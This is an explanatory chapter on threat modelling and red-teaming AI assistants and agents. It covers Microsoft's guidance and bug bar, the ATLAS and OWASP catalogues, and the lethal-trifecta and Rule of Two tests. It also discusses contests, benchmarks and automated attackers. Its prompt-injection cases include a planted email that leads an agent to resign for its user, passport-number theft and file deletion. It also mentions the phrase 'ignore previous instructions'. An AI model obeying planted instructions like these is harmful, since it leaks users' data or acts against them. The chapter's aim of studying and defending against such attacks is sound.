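The team starts by listing what the product can read, reach and change. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide from early 2026, recommends beginning with the things worth protecting rather than with known attacks. For an AI product, these include users' trust in its answers and the integrity of its actions. Microsoft says teams often under-protect such abstract assets, although failures there do the most lasting damage. The list must describe the product as it runs, because a design document may show a single box marked "model" when the product combines text from a dozen places into each prompt.

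The team then asks who could influence each input. This is often more people than it seems. For example, an invoice in a company's own shared folder may have arrived in a stranger's email, so someone outside the company may have written it.

The next step is to rate the harm and likelihood of each attack. The traditional method multiplies the two. For products used on a very large scale, Microsoft instead sets priorities by harm alone and uses likelihood to choose the response. People can deal with a rare, severe failure case by case, but frequent failures need automatic controls. One of Microsoft's reasons is that a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, though a team could account for this by also multiplying by the number of interactions. Its better reason is that people take false comfort in a small probability and come under pressure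 to dismiss severe risks. For a new kind of attack, the probability is also mostly a guess.

Finally, the team decides which threats to prevent, which to detect and which to accept. Microsoft also asks for a list of things the product must never do, whatever the benefit. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people affected, it should reconsider the feature.

### An assistant with email, files and the web

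Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads an employee's email, opens and edits files in shared storage, browses the web and sends messages. A first threat model might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

| Input | Who can influence it | Serious result | Harm and likelihood | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant forwards confidential messages | High harm, likely | Prevent: the user approves any message to an outside address |
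| Shared files | Colleagues, partners and anyone whose attachment an employee saved | The assistant alters a contract | High harm, less likely | Detect: log every edit and keep old versions |
| Web pages | Site owners, advertisers and people who post comments | The assistant puts private data into a web address and opens it | High harm, fairly likely | Prevent: block addresses that the model composed itself |
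| The user's own request | The employee | The assistant writes something offensive | Low harm, likely | Accept, with a basic filter |
| Any of the first three | As above | The assistant gives a false summary | Varies, fairly likely | Accept in part: show the original beside the summary |

Entries in different rows can also combine. A web page can't read anyone's mailbox, but if the assistant opens both in the same session, the page can contain instructions to search the mail. Microsoft says that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, where nobody has enforced a limit.

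The false summary is the hardest threat in the table to handle. Showing users the originals helps only if somebody checks them, and the company sells the assistant so that people don't have to read them. If the company accepts a threat, it still needs a plan, such as a way for users to report bad summaries. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter step list for developers, acknowledges that the controls make a product slower and more complex, and that somebody has to staff the logging and approvals. The team must also repeat the analysis whenever the product changes. Adding a calendar tool, for example, would give every threat in the table another possible result.

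### Shared catalogues of attacks

A team is unlikely to put an attack it has never seen in the table, so public catalogues of attacks are useful. MITRE's ATLAS organises attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting access or taking data out. Each tactic has numbered techniques, all with descriptions and many with countermeasures and case studies. For instance, AML.T0056 covers getting a language model to reveal its system prompt (the product maker's standing instructions).

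OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, publishes a similar top ten for products built on language models. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples and attack scenarios, and suggests ways to prevent it. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. OWASP also has a list of threats to agents, and Microsoft refers developers to it when their product can use tools. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and discusses the limits of known defences. It is useful for settling disagreements about terminology.

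Once a team has listed its product's inputs, it can go through a catalogue of attacks and check whether anyone could use each technique on any of those inputs. The numbers that catalogues give their entries also help people who have never met compare findings. For example, 0din, a bug bounty programme for AI faults, labels its fault classes with both ATLAS and OWASP numbers.

A company can't learn from the catalogues how much an attack matters to its own product. 0din treats the leak of a system prompt as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organisation's strategy or methods, and OWASP lists it in its top ten. Microsoft excludes it from its vulnerability ratings. Each position is reasonable for some products, because a leak is serious if the prompt contains a password but not if it contains only an instruction to be polite.

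An attack can be listed in a catalogue such as ATLAS without evidence that criminals use it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined case studies drawn mainly from ATLAS, along with some well-known papers that claimed to be practical, and narrowed them to eight. Only one was a clear case of criminals making money. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government office's face check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Most of the others were researchers' experiments or flaws that somebody had reported to the company.

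Raff and colleagues' choice of cases had an important effect on this result. They excluded attacks on models by people who didn't use machine learning themselves, such as the attack on Microsoft's Tay. The same rule would exclude a prompt injection that a criminal writes by hand, so their count is of little use for judging attacks on assistants.

### When a successful attack is not a vulnerability

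After release, a company needs a rule for sorting reported faults. This written rule, called a bug bar, defines which faults count as security vulnerabilities and how severe each is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement on machine learning to Microsoft's bug bar. Microsoft (2023) later announced a fuller classification, intended to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing severity.

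Microsoft classifies prompt injections by their result. An injection is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. If the attacker can only influence the text the model produces, Microsoft treats the injection as a content issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

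The ratings for other attacks also depend on the product. Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions about other people or shows them its output, but Low if it affects only the attacker. Copying a model is Critical if its design or parameters are confidential and Low if they are public.

As Microsoft has argued, influence on a model's output can't count as a vulnerability in itself. Otherwise, a restaurant review that made a summary more flattering could be one. The rule also helps engineers focus on problems they can fix. They may be unable to stop a model from being influenced by a planted sentence, but they can block the route by which data leaves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. He says the vendors fixed almost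 all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking that route.

The objection to this classification is that false text can do serious harm by itself. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant put the attacker's bank account number in its summary of a supplier's email, and an employee pays the invoice to that account. Under a literal reading of the classification, this is a content issue, because no data has leaked and the assistant has only answered. Yet Microsoft's own threat modelling guide lists misleading people through manipulated output as a possible goal of attackers.

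A rating can also go out of date. An injection that only changes a summary today could forward email after the next release adds that ability. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. Microsoft's rule seems sound for deciding what to fix this week, but a company that also used it to decide what to keep on file would discard injections that are harmless now and lose its record of what will work once the product can do more.

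### Two quick tests for agents

A full threat model takes time, and many people who connect tools to a language model never make one. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers them a shorter test. An agent has what he calls the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can then use an indirect prompt injection to steal the data. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three.

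The imaginary assistant fails this test. Its mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can email it, and the assistant can send messages. Removing its ability to send messages would not be enough, because it could still leak data through an image or a link. Microsoft describes an even narrower route, in which an outsider learns one bit of information each time by seeing whether the assistant used a certain tool.

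Willison doesn't accept a filter as a substitute. He writes that vendors often claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, but that in web security this is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser project. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

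- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Under Meta's test, an agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a booking. In his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes because his own trifecta test covers only data theft. An assistant that could read outside email and delete files, but couldn't send anything out, would pass his test and fail Meta's.

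Meta's example is an email assistant much like this one, and each way of making it comply has a drawback. It could read messages only from trusted senders, which would make it useless for enquiries from new customers. It could work without any private data, but Meta suggests this only for something like a test environment. Or it could write only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft, which is the choice in the table above. This last option keeps most of the product's value. However, users who approve fifty drafts a day may stop reading them, and Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly.

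Both tests, applied strictly, rule out an assistant that answers customers overnight from the company's records. They also rule out a coding agent that reads bug reports from the public, consults private code and publishes a fix, all without human involvement. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's tool for connecting agents, which combined those three abilities. A travel agent that searches the web and pays with the user's card would have to stop for confirmation. Meta admits that some uses people want don't fit its rule well, including background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

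Companies still sell agents with all three properties. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, that agents already deployed in businesses often have all three. The tests are therefore more useful for showing where a product needs supervision than for deciding whether it should be allowed.

An agent that passes Meta's rule can also be unsafe. For example, an agent that reads public comments and removes the abusive ones has no access to private data, so it has only properties A and C. A planted comment could still get it to delete a rival's posts. Whether the agent passes depends on how broadly the team interprets "sensitive systems".

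### Whether most companies need a robust model

The measures so far restrict what a product can do. A company could instead try to make the model itself robust, meaning hard to fool, but Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not. A robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs because it ignores weak clues that help with prediction but that an attacker could fake. Training one can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

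Their argument uses a simple model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the normal model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which simplifies to 1 − A + pA. The robust model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

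z = pA

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a drop of no more than 0.95 percentage points. This threshold doesn't account for the cost of the extra training.

The result changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes, as Raff and colleagues recognise. A borrower whom a bank approved by mistake may repay the loan, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation gives

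z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

With r at 10, the company in the example could justify losing 8.7 points of accuracy, and with r at 100 it could justify losing almost 48. But if only one input in a million is an attack, it could justify losing less than a hundredth of a point, even with r at 100. The decision therefore depends on r and on the share of inputs that are attacks, and few companies know either number.

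Raff and colleagues suggest estimating what share of a model's decisions involve attacks by having people check a random sample. If they check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%, provided that the checkers would recognise an attack. Companies can also make attacks less worthwhile without affecting the model's accuracy, for example by requiring a credit card to open an account, adding hand-written rules, or retraining every quarter so that old attacks stop working.

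They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the model, but think other tools can largely handle attempts to extract private data. They also doubt that many people would steal a model when they could build their own. That argument is weaker for the largest language models, which very few companies can afford to build.

The paper makes exceptions for banks, governments and their suppliers, and commercially successful companies whose models other businesses build on. The last group includes most companies that sell large language models. The researchers also conclude that Cylance had few alternatives to a more robust model, because attackers could study a copy of its antivirus product at home.

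*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) supports the same side with evidence about attackers. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's answer, and many research attacks use it to find the most damaging change. The researchers, who included employees of Meta and the antivirus company Norton, argued that actual attackers use simple tactics instead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also conducted the phishing-detector study that NIST cites, which found that attackers used similarly simple methods.

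*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one. But it cites an earlier paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent check. Attackers may not need gradients anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. The absence of gradients from real attacks shows that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, which can still succeed.

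### What Google found on the public web

The best public evidence on how often attackers try to exploit assistants comes from Google's April 2026 study of prompt injections on web pages. The researchers searched for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection, so they had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and then checked the results by hand.

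Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners planted jokes that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked assistants to include useful context in summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading, presumably to waste their resources.

Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and some that contained instructions for the assistant to delete the files on the user's machine. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

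The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The scan left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. It also did not cover private email, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to plant one. It counted injections but did not measure how often assistants followed the injected instructions. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

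The injections were crude, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues' account of how attackers behave. The evidence gives less support to the conclusion that a company can wait. A fraudster who wants to evade a bank's model has to find out how it reacts, but anyone can put an injection on a web page, and every assistant that visits will read it. If the assistant can send email or delete files, a successful attack may also do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, and Raff and colleagues' own equation favours robustness when attacks do that much more harm.

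Language models complicate that choice because none of them fully resists prompt injection, and a business that buys its model can't retrain it. Raff and colleagues' advice to change the system around the model is therefore still good for most builders of agents, even though their estimate of the danger doesn't apply to language models. A company that logs the injections its own assistant encounters would also have a better basis for its next threat model than Google's survey.

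## Testing a product by attacking it

A threat model is a set of predictions about how people will attack a product, and a red team checks those predictions by carrying out the attacks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest published accounts of this work, draws on 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had conducted since 2021. Apps and features made up 45% of the total, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The team therefore spent most of its effort on software customers might use, in which the model is only one part.

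### How an exercise runs

Suppose a company wants to test the assistant from the previous section, which reads email, edits files, browses the web and sends messages. The red team and the product's owners first agree on the scope, which might be the bare model, the assistant with all its filters, or the live service including its servers and accounts. Attacks on the bare model are quick to run and easy to repeat, but the results are a poor guide to the security of a product that adds filters or tools.

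The tests should also cover ordinary software. In one of Microsoft's cases, a video-processing application relied on an outdated component. Without having to fool a model, an attacker could have used a crafted file to make the server send requests to internal systems. The abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a talk by the same red team at BlueHat India in 2024, makes the broader point that prompt injection gets the attention, but traditional security failures still come first. One of its examples is credentials in the source code of a Copilot product.

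The team then decides what its imaginary attacker knows and can spend. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its Gemini models. The attacker can plant text in an email or a calendar entry, but can't change the user's request and doesn't know the private data in advance. The attacker can, however, query the model many times while preparing the attack. Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than 10 dollars to develop, so a red team that gives up after a dozen hand-written attempts is simulating a less determined attacker than this one.

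The team should also define a successful attack before it starts testing. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the right tool with the right private data and the attacker's destination. If Gemini only wrote the command out as text, the attack had failed, because no data would have been sent. A looser definition would have given a higher success rate for the same model. It also helps to agree in advance on the success rate that would delay a release, because a team about to launch can find almost any rate acceptable.

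Microsoft's team records the same five things for each finding: the system, the person attacking it, the techniques, the weakness that let them work, and the impact. For a planted email, the person is a stranger who knows the user's address. The weakness has two parts, a model that follows instructions in the email and software that sends messages without asking the user. Recording both matters because different engineers would fix them. The person need not be hostile, since ordinary users cause some harm by accident.

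A model may answer the same input differently each time, so the record of an attack needs to include the number of tries and successes, the exact text, the model version and the settings. Without these, an engineer who can't reproduce the attack can't tell whether a colleague has fixed the fault or the attack failed by chance.

After the repair, the team attacks again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle, and Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of it. The repeat test should include new variants of the original attack, since a repair may block only one wording. It should also include ordinary tasks, to measure how much less useful a repair has made the product. For one defence, Shi and colleagues added a warning after the retrieved text, telling the assistant not to reveal the user's private information. The warning stopped many attacks, but they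 noted that a user may want the assistant to share private data with someone trusted, such as a passport number with an airline.

Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, but they don't expect the cycles of attacking and fixing to end with a secure product. The effort needed to deter an attacker is much higher for an assistant with access to a company's bank account than for one that suggests recipes.

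### What people find and what programs find

Microsoft's red team automates part of its work with PyRIT, an open-source program that generates attacks, rewrites them (for instance in another encoding) and scores the answers. A program can send thousands of variants and repeat each one often enough to estimate its success rate. At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues started by attacking Gemini by hand and found their first successful injections that way. They soon couldn't keep up, because the model's answers varied from run to run and new versions arrived quickly.

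Programs also find attacks that a person would be unlikely to write. One Google program adds random fragments of text to a planted instruction and keeps those that make the model more likely to follow it. The resulting attack can work even if a person can't read it.

But a program searches for what it has been told to find, so it is poor at detecting harms that nobody has defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, describe testing how a chatbot responded to a user in distress. Somebody has to decide what a good answer to such a user would be before anyone can count bad ones. Language models can score hate speech reasonably well, but the team considers them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where it relies on experts. People who know a language and its culture can also recognise an offensive answer that a test translated from English would miss.

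Simple attacks devised by people can also work. When Microsoft's team tested a model that accepted both text and images, the model refused harmful requests typed as text but complied when the team wrote the instructions on top of an image. The attack required no mathematics, which fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found about real attackers. Unlike automated testing, manual testing may require people to spend their days reading disturbing output, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend mental health support for them.

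Red teaming is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how often they will occur. The number of successful attacks depends on the testers' skill and the hours they spend, so if one team reports 40, another might have found 10 or 200. Microsoft describes red teaming as a first step, after which other groups measure and manage the risks.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described the most developed automated red team that any of these companies had made public. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trained a language model to attack the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which the agent views pages, clicks and types for the user.

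OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries things and receives a reward when it achieves its goal. The method suits this task because a serious attack may take many steps, such as opening a mailbox, finding a document and sending it, and only the last step shows whether the attack worked.

While reasoning about an attack, the attacking model can send a planted text to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond to the text and returns a trace of the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the text, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. The trace is more informative than a pass or fail result. If it shows that the agent read the planted instruction but rejected it because it came from a stranger, the attacker can revise the text to address that. Outsiders never see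 the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to stay ahead of theirs.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-team campaign or in outside reports.

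OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed, and releases them. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the traces to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context, and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate it and add it to the same loop.

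In the post, OpenAI didn't report how often the attacker succeeded before or after retraining, or whether the retrained agent became worse at ordinary browsing. The post is therefore good evidence of how the loop works, but it provides almost no evidence of how much the loop helps. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Fortune (2025) noted that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had also warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

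In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a successor called GPT-Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) and other outlets reported that it trains by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models improve together. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of an existing injection contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not met in training. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the people found one in 13%. Some of the difference may come from volume, since a program can try far more attacks than a person.

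OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train its products. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection. That month, Anthropic published results showing little difference between the same two models on a benchmark of indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card (the document a company publishes about a model's tests) for its own Claude Opus 5. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time.

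Both claims could be true, because the benchmarks test different attacks. Training against one attacker may also help mostly against the kinds of attack it produces. Each company chose a test on which its own model looked good, and anyone who read only one announcement would have misjudged how much GPT-5.6 Sol had improved.

### Microsoft's contest with 839 attackers

Microsoft has also let the public attack a simulated email assistant, in a contest where 839 people competed for prizes (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Each attack was an email. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a message with specified contents to a specified address. For that to happen, the assistant had to retrieve the attacker's email and the defences had to miss it.

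The organisers told participants how the defences worked and which stages each attempt had passed, but didn't show them the assistant's replies or the exact name of its sending tool. Participants could try as often as they liked without penalty, so the test was fairly generous to attackers.

In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, participants made 370,724 submissions. About 3,000 of them, or less than 1%, succeeded completely. Roughly 24,400 got the assistant to send the intended message, but detectors flagged about 21,400 of those. Flagged emails triggered the sending tool about 19% of the time and unflagged emails only 4%, so disguising an attack to get it past a detector also tended to make it less effective. One successful email read like a hurried note from a colleague who was in trouble with the boss and promised pizza and beer in return for help. A filter that blocked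 every message like that would also block a lot of legitimate office email.

The 1% figure makes the defences look better than they were, because a team could fail 300 times, learn from those failures, and then break in. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. In the setting that used GPT-4o-mini and required attackers to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried got past Microsoft's text classifier. About 32% got past a language model that the organisers had prompted to classify each email as an attack or not, and 17% got through when every defence was switched on.

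Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the text classifier, and 506 before first beating the judge. These averages understate the effort because they leave out teams that never succeeded, and the number of submissions varied enormously between teams. The averages are still useful to a company that can limit attempts. If a mail system blocks a sender after 20 suspicious messages, a defence that usually takes hundreds of tries to beat is worth much more than one that takes a few dozen, though an attacker can get round the limit by using many accounts. The judge also cost much more to run than the classifier.

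For a second phase in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences using what they had learned and invited new attacks. Nobody got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, but this phase drew only about a quarter as many submissions as the first, and the organisers can't say which changes helped because they made at least six at once.

### Why passing a fixed test proves little

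After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks against models that participants had never faced. One was Meta SecAlign, a research model that Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. Fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against it on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the contest's attacks did. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the success rate rose from at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks to about 23%.

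The earlier benchmarks typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from a few templates, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. A model can learn to refuse those phrases without learning to distrust a stranger's email. The replays ran without detectors, so their rates aren't comparable with the contest's 1%. The rates are also minimum estimates in one sense, because nobody rewrote the attacks for the new models.

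At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini by building several programs that plant text in an email or calendar entry and use Gemini's responses to improve the text. In each test, the program searched for a single text that would work across many different conversations, since a reusable attack can reach many users with little extra effort. The researchers then tried that text on conversations the program had not used in its search.

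Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against its predecessor, Gemini 2.0. They then ran 1,799 old attacks on both versions, and 92% succeeded against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against Gemini 2.5. When the attack programs could adapt their attacks to Gemini 2.5, however, the best one used a calendar entry to steal a passport number in 94.6% of the test conversations. Shi and colleagues wrote that without the adaptive test they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

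The comparison between 18% and 94.6% somewhat exaggerates the difference. The lower figure is an average over many attacks and several tools, while the higher one is for the best attack in one scenario. Other adaptive attacks did much worse against the new model, and one failed completely. The tests also left out the extra safeguards in the public product. Even so, an attacker needs only one method that works, so the best attack is a better guide to a defender's risk than the average.

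The researchers also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, each against three attack programs. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed against the unprotected model. In the other eight combinations they did worse, probably because the defence gave the attack program confusing feedback without making the model any safer. A tester who used only adaptive attacks would have overrated those defences, so it is sensible to run both kinds. This testing takes considerable computing time, and to save some of it, Shi and colleagues compared the eight defences in only one scenario.

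The same thing has happened to defences from outside the big companies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These defences had generally done well in their inventors' own tests. The inventors may have tested honestly but weakly, because a fixed test takes less time and money and they had no particular reason to try hard to break their own defences. The broken defences in NIST's account followed the same pattern, so a buyer has good reason to discount any new defence that nobody outside the company has tried to beat.

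### How repeated attempts add up

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula given earlier. A defence that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 (p = 0.1%) would therefore let through about 9.5% of attackers who each make 100 attempts (1 − 0.999^100). It would let through 63% of those who make 1,000 attempts, which a program can do overnight.

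Anthropic's system cards report rates for one attempt and for many, so this formula can be compared with real tests. The figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 come from the July 2026 card that Schneier on Security quoted, and those for Opus 4.6 come from a February 2026 card that VentureBeat reported on. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's figures on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

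| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

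The measured rates are lower than the prediction every time, and the gap becomes very large after many attempts. This is mainly because some targets are easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time in one of ten scenarios and never succeeds in the other nine. The average rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts success in 99.4% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because more attempts make no difference in the nine scenarios that never fail. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, so its average over any mixture of easy and hard targets is lower than its value at the average p.

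Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and a method that works on one user may work on thousands of others with the same product. If the tester used a fixed set of attacks, the formula could underestimate an adaptive attacker's success. It is safest to use the formula as a warning about small values of p, and to ask for measured rates at several values of k.

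The rate for Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on the task. None of 200 attempts succeeded when the model wrote code in a restricted environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the 200-attempt rate was 78.6%, which Anthropic's added safeguards reduced to 57.1%.

### Two rankings of the same 15 models

Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI to compare single-message attacks with attacks over longer conversations (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). It sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations across all the models. In the longer conversations, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona, split a task into harmless-looking parts or escalate gradually.

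Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. The range for attacks through conversations was 7.89% to 88.30%. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% with single prompts to 73.35% with conversations, and the rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt rate, but conversations raised it to 11.16%, about five times as high. CFO Dive reported that an earlier study by the same researchers found open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) two to ten times as vulnerable to conversations as to single prompts.

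The models also ranked differently in conversations than on single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of single prompts, so a buyer who looked only at that test would have chosen GPT-5.4 over it, but it had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversations. Settings also affected failure rates. Turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%.

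All three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than against single prompts, by 26 to 35 percentage points, which suggests a problem with the comparison. An attacker who can send several messages can always start with the single prompt that works, so extra messages could not have made attackers less successful if they had the same goals and skill in both tests. The tests must therefore differ in other ways, such as the harmful requests they contain or the tricks they use. The study is convincing evidence that one score can't substitute for the other, but weaker evidence about how much danger the extra messages add.

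Small differences in its rankings also mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversations, so a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because attacks from the same conversation were not independent. GPT-5.4 Nano, at 12.61%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 13.36%, were effectively tied.

Conley and Chang also chose the prompts partly because they were known to work, and they tested models without the filters or instructions that a product would add. They acknowledge both limits. Many of the attacks were jailbreaks meant to produce content such as hate speech or profanity, so the scores are of limited use to a company worried about instructions planted in email. SC Media nonetheless described the attacks as prompt injection.

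SC Media quoted Cisco's conclusion that if no model is safe under repeated attack, security has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring. Cisco sells AI security products of this kind, which is a reason to want the test repeated by somebody who sells neither models nor filters. The conclusion may still be right, since Microsoft and Google have reached much the same one about injection.

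### What a buyer should ask about a score

Companies differ in what they disclose. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, with rates for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI reported one score, for known attacks on connected services. Meta tested its open Llama models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, although it had been unusually open about Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 a year earlier. A company that publishes nothing avoids revealing a poor result, and a careless buyer may take the absence of results as a good sign.

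*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) warns that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". It also lists questions for people planning such tests, though a buyer reading the score from someone else's test needs a shorter list.

- What did the testers attack, the bare model or a product with filters? The answer should include the version and settings, since one setting halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast.
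- Was it a jailbreak test or an indirect injection test? A company whose assistant reads outside email should care mostly about injection.
- How many attempts did each attacker get, and could the attacker adapt? A one-attempt rate from a fixed list is only a lower bound.
- What counted as success, and who decided? A planted instruction that changes the tone of a summary and one that sends out a passport number should not count equally.
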